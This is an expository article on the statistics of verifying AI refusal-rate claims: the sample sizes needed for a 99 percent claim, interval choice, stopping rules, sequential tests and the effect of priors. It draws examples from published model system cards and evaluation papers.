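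Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that this picture requires only exchangeability. Romeijn (2009), in *Inductive Logic and Statistics*, sets out the theorem in both directions. Anyone who assumes a fixed but unknown θ, has a prior over it, and treats the trials as independent given θ will make exchangeable predictions, because the probability of a sequence then depends only on its totals. Conversely, if someone's predictions for an unlimited series of trials are exchangeable, they match those of a person who believes in an unknown θ and has some particular prior over it. That prior need not be uniform, or even a beta distribution.

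There is a version for a limited number of trials, which Zabell explains with urns. For 100 trials, imagine 101 urns, each holding 100 balls. The first has no balls marked "failure", the next has one, and so on up to an urn with 100. Someone picks an urn, with whatever probabilities you like, and draws out all its balls at random. Every exchangeable set of beliefs about 100 trials is equivalent to one such choice of probabilities for the urns. If each urn is equally likely, the rule of succession follows exactly. The philosopher C. D. Broad reached the same rule for a finite urn in 1918 and found that its size makes no difference. (Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had got there in 1799.)

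De Finetti thought his theorem made θ dispensable. He held that probabilities are only degrees of belief, and if exchangeable beliefs about observable results yield the same predictions, there is no need for an unobservable chance behind them. Romeijn concludes nearly the opposite, that hypotheses about θ are worth keeping because they make it much easier to specify predictions. Both views give the same numbers for a refusal test. But the theorem helps anyone uneasy about a long-run rate that no finite test can verify, because they can ask instead about the share of failures in a large finite batch of requests.

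Whether the trials in a test are exchangeable depends on how the tester ran it, and the safest method is random selection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a survey estimates how many households have dogs by drawing 400 at random from about 129 million, so a household's position in the sample can't matter. A refusal test comes close to this if the tester draws requests at random from one large pool and keeps the model version, settings and grader the same throughout.

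Changing the model halfway breaks the condition. In Laplace's extreme case, somebody swaps the coin before every throw, so earlier throws give no information about later ones. Running 150 requests in English and then 150 in Hindi can also break it, because a failure on trial 200 is then evidence about Hindi in particular. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating the subtasks of a benchmark separately for a similar reason. Repeated runs of one prompt also resemble each other more than runs of different prompts do, so Kher and colleagues give each of 100 harmful prompts its own θ and beta update instead of pooling the counts.

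A tester cannot tell from the posterior that the assumption has failed. Two failures in 100 trials lead to Beta(3, 99) whether the failures are scattered or back to back. A tester who worries about bursts of failures, perhaps because a server fault might switch off a safeguard for a minute, does not regard the trials as exchangeable and needs a model that accounts for time.

The test prompts must also be exchangeable with the future requests for which the developer wants to predict refusals. Shuffling the prompts removes any pattern in their order, but it doesn't make them resemble what users will ask next month.

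## How many tests a 99 percent claim needs

To support a 99 percent claim at the 95 percent level, a developer needs at least 299 trials with no failures. With one failure, the minimum rises to 473. These figures assume that the trials are independent once θ is fixed, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the prompts come from the kind of requests the claim covers.

### Tests with no failures

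A *zero-failure test* supports the claim only if no trial fails. To find how long it has to be, take a model right at the limit, with a failure rate of 0.01. It passes each trial with probability 0.99, so it passes n independent trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 100 trials that is 37 percent, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence. The tester wants a run so long that a model at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. Its length is the solution of

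(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

which is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ). With θ = 0.01 the answer is 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials. Models with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass, so one calculation covers them all.

| Claim | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed, 95 percent level | Clean trials needed, 99 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
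| 99.99 percent | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Adding a nine to the claimed refusal rate multiplies the number of trials by ten, while moving from the 95 to the 99 percent level increases it by only about half. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same three sample sizes for the 95 percent level.

Because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very nearly −θ, n is about 3/θ. Equivalently, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on θ is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Kaur applies the exact bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that passed all 520 would have an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about one failure in 174. For other confidence levels, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the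 chance of error the tester will accept.

This is a frequentist bound. If θ were any higher than 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance, which is different from saying that θ has a 95 percent probability of being below 3/n. A Bayesian with a uniform prior can give that kind of probability, and needs almost the same sample size, 298 trials. After n refusals the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), which puts a probability of 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ on failure rates above 0.01. The exponent is n + 1 because the uniform prior has the same effect here as one extra refusal. This is also true when there are k failures. The frequentist bound is then the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), while the Bayesian's posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), so the Bayesian always needs exactly one trial fewer.

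### Allowing some failures

A tester can also allow a few failures, but the test must then be longer. The tester sets the limit on failures beforehand, then calculates how many trials are needed so that a model with θ = 0.01 would stay within that limit at most 5 percent of the time.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest observed failure rate that passes | Chance of passing if θ is 0.005 | Chance of passing if θ is 0.001 |
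|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 46% | 99% |

In the election test described earlier, Claude Fable 5 apparently failed on two of 300 requests. With two failures, Anthropic would have needed 628 requests to support a 99 percent claim.

The observed failure rate has to be well below 1 percent in every row. Ten failures in 1,000 trials, an observed refusal rate of exactly 99 percent, give the claim a probability of only about 42 percent with a uniform prior, and the frequentist upper bound on the failure rate is 1.7 percent. To support the claim at the 95 percent level, a test of 1,000 trials can have at most four failures, and a test of 10,000 can have at most 83, an observed failure rate of 0.83 percent. The permitted rate approaches 1 percent as the test grows but always stays below it.

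*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bounds to programs trained by trial and error. It reports that showing with 90 percent confidence that a program fails at most 5 percent of the time takes only 45 runs without a failure, but the number of runs needed rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

The last two columns of the table show how a short test disadvantages a good model. A model that fails one time in 200 has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22). Failing a zero-failure test is therefore weak evidence against a model, because most models with that failure rate would fail it too. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting what it is looking for, which here is that the claim is true. To give this model an 80 percent chance of passing, the tester needs about 1,950 trials and must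 allow up to 12 failures.

Showing that one model is better than another takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A test that is large enough to support a 99 percent claim can therefore be far too small to show an improvement over last year's model.

### Error bars near 0 and 100 percent

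Published results often come with a "±" instead of an upper bound. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which, as noted earlier, is zero when every trial passes. The formula also fails when there are only a few failures. Bowyer and colleagues show that the interval can then extend below 0 or above 100 percent. Here are the 95 percent intervals for the failure rate after 300 trials:

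| Failures in 300 trials | Usual ± | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 1 | −0.32% to 0.99% | 0.06% to 1.86% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| 3 | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0.34% to 2.90% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

The middle row is the most likely to mislead. A developer with one failure in 300 trials could compute the usual margin of error, see that the interval for the failure rate ends at 0.99 percent, and wrongly announce that the test supports a 99 percent claim. With one failure, that claim takes 473 trials.

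The usual formula measures chance variation at the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate. The *Wilson interval* instead calculates the standard error for each candidate value of θ and includes every θ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ. A true rate of 0.01 produces plenty of variation in 300 trials even if the observed rate is zero, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point.

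The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a standard error. Its upper end is the value of θ at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5 percent. Its lower end is the value at which the probability of seeing that number or more is 2.5 percent.

Because these intervals leave out 2.5 percent at each end, their upper limit is stricter than the one-sided bound that gives 299. A developer who wants the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval to stay below 1 percent needs 368 trials with no failures.

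Specialists differ over which interval to use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail data, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer either Wilson or a beta posterior because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares coverage, which is how often each type of interval contains the true rate. Clopper-Pearson coverage almost always exceeded the nominal 95 percent, while Wilson coverage fell to 89 percent in the worst case, a test of 11 trials.

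Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for a published bound on a rare failure. With a one-sided Wilson bound, 268 trials without a failure would be enough to support a 99 percent claim, but a model with a true refusal rate of exactly 99 percent passes 268 trials in a row 6.8 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent. Wilson intervals are fine for describing a model's performance, but a developer who promises "at least 99 percent" should be wary of a method that can set the bound on the failure rate too low.

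### How many trials a "±" implies

A reader can sometimes run the formula backward. If the trials are independent and "±" is one standard error, then

n = p(1 − p) / (±)²

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 99.53 percent, ± 0.08 percent, for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai. If 0.08 is the standard error, the number of trials is 0.9953 × 0.0047 / 0.0008², or about 7,300. If it is the half-width of a 95 percent interval, the number is 1.96² times as large, or about 28,000. Both estimates could be off by more than 10 percent from rounding alone, since the unrounded margin could be between 0.075 and 0.085.

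With 7,300 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.6 percent, below the 1 percent that a 99 percent claim allows. Any serious doubt about the claim therefore has to come from the grading, the choice of prompts, or dependence between trials.

The same calculation gives very different trial counts for the odd API margins noted earlier. If "±" is one standard error, Fable 5.1's margin implies about 950 independent trials and Claude Opus 5's implies about 13,800.

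The card also omits the margin of error when it gives Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate as "0%" on acceptable requests that Anthropic sent through the API. For the older Fable 5, it gives 0.01 percent, ± 0.01 percent. The 0% result is still uncertain, and how uncertain depends on the number of requests. If Fable 5.1 refused none of 950 requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3 percent. If it refused none of 10,000, the bound is 0.03 percent. The developer could remove the ambiguity by printing the number of refusals and the number of trials, but few developers do. Kaur looked at nine public documents about advanced models and found only one harmful-response rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

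### Testing until the result looks good

These sample sizes hold only if the tester fixed the number of trials in advance and reported every one. A developer could instead run the 299-trial test, see a failure, and start again with 299 new trials until one run is clean. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of a clean run on each attempt. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

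If the developer publishes only the clean run, readers see 299 trials without a failure, and with a uniform prior they would give the claim a 95 percent probability. When the tenth run is the clean one, the nine discarded runs contain about 28 failures on average. If readers could count all 2,990 trials, the probability would be about 59 percent. Bayesians and frequentists agree about this case because the developer has hidden most of the evidence.

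They disagree when the developer hides nothing. Suppose a tester works through the sample sizes in the earlier table in order. She runs 299 trials and stops if there are no failures. Otherwise she continues to 473 and stops if there is at most one, then to 628 with at most two, then to 773 with at most three. She reports every trial. Each step alone has a 5 percent false-pass rate, but a model with θ = 0.01 passes at some step about 11 percent of the time. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that, in general, using the ordinary cutoff at every look raises the chance of a false rejection above 5 percent. Setting stricter cutoffs for the individual looks corrects this.

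For a Bayesian, the tester's plan for when to stop doesn't affect the posterior. If she stops at 473 trials with one failure, the probability of her exact sequence of results is θ(1 − θ)⁴⁷², whether she planned 473 trials from the start or extended a shorter test. Bayes's theorem uses the data only through that expression. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage welcomed this in 1963, writing that the irrelevance of stopping rules "restores a simplicity and freedom to experimental design" (quoted in Mayo 2023).

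Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds the opposite view, which she calls error statistics. It counts a result as good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The ladder makes a false pass more than twice as likely as a test of fixed size does, so passing it is weaker evidence, even if the final counts are identical. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) answers the complaint that this makes evidence depend on the tester's intentions by arguing that a stopping rule matters when it changes the test's actual ability to detect error.

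What about a developer whose first run was clean but who would have tried again after a failure? It would be odd to hold retests that never happened against the result. Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, argues that such an admission may be a reason to audit a researcher more strictly in future, but that it does not change the warrant for the inference already made. (QRPs are questionable research practices.)

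The two sides are partly answering different questions. The posterior describes this model, given these counts and this prior, while the 11 percent is how often the procedure passes a model at the limit. If models' true failure rates followed the prior, claims published at a posterior of 95 percent would be right at least 95 percent of the time under any stopping rule. But nobody knows how those rates are distributed, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, reports that Bayesian immunity to stopping rules holds only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. A regulator who receives claims from many developers, each free to decide when to stop, has good reason to ask for the false-pass rate as well, though a buyer with the full record and a prior she trusts can do without it.

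### Tests designed for early stopping

A tester can check the results after every trial and still keep the false-pass rate at 5 percent, if the decision rule accounts for the repeated checks from the start. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this idea to negative claims. A developer may want to claim that a model's success rate at a dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, is below a stated threshold. One success shows that the model can do the task, but showing that its success rate is below the threshold requires a one-sided test, which uses the same mathematics as a 99 percent claim. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

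Their method for early stopping is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) sets out the formula, which keeps a running likelihood ratio between two failure rates. To test a 99 percent claim, the tester could compare 0.001, the rate of a good model, with 0.01, the limit. Each refusal multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The test ends in support of the claim when the ratio reaches 20, and without support when it drops to 1/20. (Wald's own boundaries for 5 percent error rates are 19 and 1/19, so these are slightly stricter.)

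The ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials with no failures, or after 587 with one. If a second failure comes within the first 179 trials, the test stops without supporting the claim, and the developer doesn't have to run the remaining trials.

The 5 percent guarantee comes from treating the ratio as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the model is better than the limit. If θ is 0.01, the bets are fair, because 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 comes to 1. If θ is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the gambler decides when to stop. Statisticians call this kind of running total an *e-process*, and *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models with a false-rejection limit that holds at every point.

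By my calculation, a model with a failure rate of 0.001 passes this sequential test about 98 percent of the time, after an average of roughly 420 trials. A fixed test with about the same power takes 628 trials, so the sequential test saves about a third. This is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The zero-failure test is shorter, at 299 trials, but it isn't a fair comparison because it passes the same model only 74 percent of the time.

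Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also deal with tests of many capabilities at once, which give developers another way to report selectively. Suppose a developer tests 16 policy areas with 299 trials each and makes a 99 percent claim for every area with a clean run. If all 16 failure rates were just over 1 percent, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 56 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by 16, so each area needs 574 clean trials. A developer who makes a single claim about all 16 areas, and only if every run is clean, doesn't need the correction. That claim is false only if some area's failure rate is over 1 percent, and that area has less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run.

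Some stopping rules end testing once an estimate is precise, which isn't enough to support a 99 percent claim. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the interval around a rate is narrow enough. In nine trial evaluations, it would have cut the number of runs by between 57 and 97 percent while barely changing the scores. Those evaluations required a 97 percent interval less than five percentage points wide. Under a simple beta posterior, a model with no failures would meet that standard after about 80 trials, when the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3.7 percent.

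Pilditch includes a safeguard for rare events, which makes the tool more cautious when measured performance is below 1 percent. A refusal test that counts each refusal as a success would score near 100 percent and never trigger the safeguard, so the tester would have to count failures instead.

### Benchmarks with ten prompts

Other researchers have reduced the number of tests even further. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected the responses of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen prompts could estimate a model's score on several of those benchmarks, using 97 to 99 percent fewer prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean that a developer can run fewer than 299 tests to support a 99 percent claim.

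Their method comes from educational testing. It gives every prompt a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the prompt separates stricter models from more lenient ones. After each response, a program updates its estimate of the model's strictness and picks the most informative prompt next, which is one the model has about an even chance of passing. A prompt with the same discrimination that the model passes 99 percent of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information, so the program tends to avoid it.

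Choosing ten prompts for how well they distinguish between models makes sense for ranking the models, but a bound on rare failures requires a random sample. The formula (1 − θ)ⁿ applies to requests drawn at random from the pool that the claim describes, including all the easy ones on which a model fails one time in a thousand. Even ten random prompts without a failure would leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate.

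The short test bases its estimate partly on results from other models. If past models that refused these ten prompts also refused nearly everything else, the method predicts that a new model that refuses them will too. This works well on average, but the prediction could be wrong for a new model with an unusual weakness that the ten prompts don't test.

The predictions are also too imprecise for a 99 percent claim. The three fixed 25-prompt tests in the study had typical errors of about 0.04 to 0.065 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. An error of four percentage points is enough to make a model that refuses 95 percent of requests look like one that refuses 99 percent. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the score on the full benchmark. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a developer who predicted its result exactly would have no more evidence about θ than 520 trials can give. Fonseca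 Rivera and colleagues recommend short tests for frequent checks during development, but caution that reproducing a benchmark with fewer prompts does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

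## What the prior belief contributes

The figure of 298 clean trials for a 99 percent claim depends on the uniform prior. People who start with other beliefs about the failure rate θ may need fewer than 200 clean trials, or more than 400, to become 95 percent sure of the same claim.

### Three priors and one clean run

Suppose three people watch the same test. The first uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). This prior is flat over θ but not over the square root of θ, so it is neutral only on one scale. The second uses *Jeffreys's prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys designed so that the answer would not depend on the scale used to describe the rate. The third is a sceptic who has seen earlier models fail about 5 percent of the time and uses Beta(2, 38), which has a mean of 5 percent.

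| Prior | Probability that θ is at most 0.01, before testing | Clean trials needed for 95 percent | Probability after 298 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.4% | 191 | 98.6% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% | 298 | 95.0% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 38) | 5.8% | 434 | 85.1% |

The sceptic starts out giving the claim almost six times the probability that the uniform prior does, yet needs 136 more trials, because the two priors spread the rest of their probability differently. The uniform prior puts 90 percent of its probability on failure rates above 0.1, which a few dozen refusals practically eliminate. The sceptic puts 85 percent between 0.01 and 0.1, and a model that fails 2 percent of the time can easily pass 50 trials in a row. From the eighth clean trial onward, the claim is more probable under the uniform prior.

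Because updating a beta prior adds counts to it, the difference between priors can also be expressed in trials. Beta(2, 38) is the uniform prior updated on one failure in 38 trials. Someone who starts from the uniform prior and sees one failure needs 472 trials in all, so someone who starts from Beta(2, 38) needs 434 more with no further failures. Jeffreys's prior amounts to the uniform prior with half a failure and half a refusal removed, and removing the half failure reduces the number of trials needed by 107.

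### How data overrides the prior

The mean of a beta posterior is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate. The prior has the weight of a + b trials, which is one trial for Jeffreys's prior, two for the uniform prior and 40 for the sceptical one. The sceptical prior therefore affects the posterior mean considerably after 300 real trials but very little after 10,000. The next table shows two tests with the same observed failure rate, 0.5 percent.

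| Prior | 5 failures in 1,000: probability that θ is at most 0.01 | 50 failures in 10,000: mean of θ | 50 failures in 10,000: Bayesian 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 95.5% | 0.505% | 0.627% |
| Uniform | 93.4% | 0.510% | 0.632% |
| Sceptical | 89.4% | 0.518% | 0.641% |

After 1,000 trials, only the person with Jeffreys's prior can support the claim at the 95 percent level. After 10,000, all three put the probability that θ exceeds 0.01 at less than one in a million, and their remaining disagreement would not affect any practical decision.

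According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that enough evidence is almost sure to bring two opinions close together, provided neither is extreme in a technical sense. For failure rates, this holds if both people give some probability to every interval around the true θ and accept the same graded results, and if the trials are independent with the same θ throughout. A related requirement for any inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that accumulating evidence should probably come to favor true hypotheses over false ones.

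A refusal test with randomly drawn prompts is close to coin flipping, so the philosopher Mary Hesse's objection that Savage's assumptions suit coin flipping better than science has little force here. A more relevant complaint is that such theorems describe what happens as evidence grows without limit and leave open how much is enough. The beta calculation answers that question for a particular pair of priors, and it can show that 1,000 trials are too few. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. If the grader misses a third of the failures, all three people will settle on a rate that is a third too low.

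### "The model never fails"

A smooth prior gives any single value of θ a probability of zero, because there is no area under a single point of a curve. This doesn't affect a 99 percent claim, which covers an interval. But the claim that the model never fails corresponds to the single value θ = 0, so its probability starts at zero and stays there after any number of refusals.

Laplace's rule of succession has this consequence, and Wagenmakers and colleagues trace the attempts to escape it. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, wrote in 1847 that the rule's probabilities are only minimums, which other knowledge can raise. C. D. Broad's 1918 analysis inspired Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys, who argued in 1921 that a general law needs its own share of the prior. J. B. S. Haldane gave the first concrete formula in 1932, and Jeffreys published a similar one for finite populations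 a year later. Jeffreys developed the approach in his 1939 book, *Theory of Probability*. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he suggested reserving part of the prior for each of two extreme cases, that all members of a population have a property and that none do.

Suppose a buyer gives "never fails" a probability of 10 percent and spreads the other 90 percent uniformly over all failure rates. If the model never fails, n refusals in a row are certain. If it has an unknown rate drawn from the uniform distribution, their probability is 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1, and the posterior probability of "never fails" is

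(n + 1) / (n + 10)

Suppose we assign a 10 percent prior probability to the claim that a model always refuses, and spread the other 90 percent evenly over refusal rates from 0 to 1. After 299 refusals in 299 tests, the probability that the model always refuses is 300/309, or about 97 percent. After a million refusals with no failures, it is about 99.999 percent. Further refusals bring the probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1, and a single failure reduces it to zero.

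That 97 percent depends heavily on the uniform part of the prior, under which an imperfect model probably fails often. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general likelihood ratio, n/α + 1, where a larger α means that an imperfect model is expected to fail less often. If the buyer expects an imperfect model to fail about 1 percent of the time, α is 99 and the ratio after 299 refusals is only about 4. The probability of "never fails" then rises from 10 percent to 31 percent. Most of the apparent support for perfection came from comparing a perfect model with models that fail too often to be released.

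Reserving some prior probability for perfection also greatly reduces the number of trials needed to support the 99 percent claim. With 10 percent on θ = 0 and the rest uniform, 75 clean trials are enough to make the claim 95 percent probable, compared with 298 under the uniform prior alone. A reader who sees a strong conclusion from a short clean test should check whether the prior assigns a separate probability to θ = 0.

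Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that Jeffreys's approach solves the arithmetic but not the logic of induction, since no data can determine how large the lump of prior probability should be. Costa also criticizes a recent proposal that avoids the lump by assigning "confidence" instead of probability. Under that proposal, an unbroken run of successes gives a universal law full confidence, and the first exception reduces it to zero. Applied to refusals, the rule would give full confidence, after a single successful trial, that a model never fails. Costa replies, it seems rightly, that this is a rule for when to act as if the law were true and doesn't measure how plausible the law is.

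The convergence theorems also have a gap when the model never fails. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a broad version in 1982, but it requires the two people to give zero probability to the same hypotheses. A buyer with a smooth prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, while a buyer whose prior has a lump at zero does not. If the model really never fails, the second buyer will approach certainty that it never fails, while the first will always give that hypothesis zero probability. The theorems guarantee convergence only "with probability 1". The philosopher John Earman called the results "narcissistic" because each person's own prior determines which cases have probability zero and so fall outside the guarantee.

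### Beliefs that no test can change

If the prior odds of a claim are zero, no finite likelihood ratio can raise them. Similarly, a developer who starts out certain that θ is at most 0.01 will still give that claim a probability of exactly 1 after 300 failures in 1,000 trials. The posterior will only concentrate just below 0.01. According to Costa, Karl Popper considered it irrational to give any hypothesis a probability of 1, because doing so makes learning impossible.

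The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* defines a *regular* probability assignment as one that gives no possibility a probability of zero. No prior can be regular about every exact value of θ, because there are too many values to give each a positive probability. A tester can instead give positive probability to every interval, and to any single value that matters, such as zero.

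A prior can seem open-minded and still rule out learning. If a tester regards every possible sequence of results in 100 trials as equally probable, then after 99 refusals two sequences remain, one ending in a refusal and one in a failure, and they are still equally probable. The chance that the next request fails is therefore still 1/2. Treating all sequences alike is equivalent to being certain that θ is 1/2. Carnap identified this problem and instead gave equal probability to each possible *number* of failures, which leads to the rule of succession.

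### Where a prior for a model can come from

A prior that ignores what people already know can give absurd answers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies the rule of succession to human life. A ten-year-old has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives the child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year. It gives an 80-year-old a higher chance, 81/82. For a language model, the relevant knowledge could come from earlier versions, the training process, other evaluations, or incidents.

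Earlier versions are the most obvious source for a prior, because they come with counts. Suppose the previous version failed twice in 1,000 trials. Adding those counts to a uniform prior gives Beta(3, 999), so before any testing the new version would have a 99.7 percent probability of meeting the 99 percent claim. A more cautious buyer could count each old trial as a tenth of a new one. The starting probability would then be about 55 percent, and the new version would still need 235 trials without a failure to reach 95 percent. The right weight depends on how similar the two versions are, and the old data give no reason to choose a tenth over a half or a hundredth.

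Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show how hard it is to judge whether an earlier version's failure rate is a good prior. On claude.ai, the observed failure rate barely changed from the previous version, Fable 5, so the old rate was an excellent guide. On the API, it rose by almost three quarters, and a buyer who relied on the old rate would have been much too optimistic. Anthropic also notes that results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates the evaluations. A buyer who takes a prior from an old card may be using a figure from a different test.

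Other releases were closer to their predecessors, or better. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 in its evaluations of harmful requests. In tests of malicious coding requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, so a prior based on the older model would have been too pessimistic. New post-training, a new system prompt or a new safeguard can each make an older version's results a poor guide to the new version's, sometimes in only one policy area.

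Engineers have faced this problem with conventional software. US medical device rules let a manufacturer show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one gives optimistic predictions after testing, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable.

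For example, suppose the old model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. The developer then makes a change that would lower a rate of 0.1 to 0.02 but leave a rate of 0.001 unchanged, so the new model is certainly no worse. After 100 clean trials, an assessor who reuses the old prior is more than 99.99 percent sure that the rate is 0.001, because a model that fails 10 percent of the time would almost never pass all 100. But the improvement made the bad case harder to detect, since a model that fails 2 percent of the time passes all 100 trials 13 percent of the time. The correct probability that the rate is 0.001 is therefore only 87 percent.

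The training process gives weaker guidance. Anthropic states that it trained Fable 5.1 to behave in line with a published constitution. This is a good reason to expect a failure rate far below 50 percent, but it does not help choose between 0.5 and 5 percent. Anthropic also says that output quality varies by language, which is a reason not to assume that a failure rate measured in English applies to Hindi.

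Results from other evaluations must be used carefully because their trials are often of a different kind. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on, trying to obtain working cyberattacks. These should not be added as 6,500 trials to a prior about ordinary harmful requests, because the testers were pursuing a small set of tasks and adapting as they went, and their results provide little evidence about requests involving drugs or self-harm.

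Incident reports rarely include the number of requests that preceded the failure, but they can still change a prior. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A buyer could respond similarly to a reported failure by widening the prior or moving some of its probability toward higher failure rates.

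### The objection that developers can choose their answer

A developer who picks the prior Beta(1, 299) for the failure rate is 95 percent sure, before running any trials, that the model refuses at least 99 percent of the time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that an unrepresentative prior can make an assessment too pessimistic or dangerously optimistic, and a developer with a product to sell has an obvious incentive to err toward optimism.

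Logic alone cannot identify the correct prior. Keynes and Carnap both hoped to derive probabilities from the logical form of statements, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely regard the core of that project as fatally flawed. Even for a single unknown rate, one can defend either the uniform prior or Jeffreys's prior as neutral, and they differ by 107 clean trials. Savage accepted that honest people could disagree in this way and was not troubled by it, which is reasonable between colleagues but less so between a seller and a buyer.

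One remedy is to report the result under several priors. A developer with 298 clean trials could publish all three probabilities from the first table, 98.6, 95.0 and 85.1 percent, and readers would see that the conclusion depends on the prior. With 50 failures in 10,000 trials, they would see that the choice of prior hardly matters. This works only if at least one of the priors is seriously sceptical.

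The developer could instead report the likelihood, which is the probability of the results at each value of θ, and let readers supply their own priors. For independent trials, this requires only the number of failures and the number of trials. But the likelihood alone does not determine how strongly the data favor one *range* of rates over another. The 299 refusals favored "never fails" over the alternative by 300 to 1 or by 4 to 1, depending on which failure rates the buyer thought an imperfect model might have.

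A regulator could also prescribe a sceptical prior for everyone. With Beta(2, 38), no developer could pass with fewer than 434 clean trials, whatever it believed about its own model. But fewer good models would pass. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 65 percent chance of getting through 434 trials without a failure, compared with 74 percent for 298 trials.

Frequentists avoid the dispute by not using a prior. The 5 percent limit on false passes in a 299-trial test holds whatever the developer believes. This is an advantage when the party making the claim also wants it to be true, because a developer cannot use a good reputation to argue for a shorter test. However, a regulator with good reason for suspicion gets no extra protection.

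The guarantee also doesn't account for how many bad models take the test. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 90 have a failure rate of 0.011 and 10 have a rate of 0.001. In a 299-trial test, about three of the bad models and seven of the good ones will pass. Roughly 30 percent of the published claims will be false, even though each bad model had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. To estimate that percentage, a regulator needs a prior, which is some idea of what the models are like before they take the test.

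## Repeated runs of the same prompt

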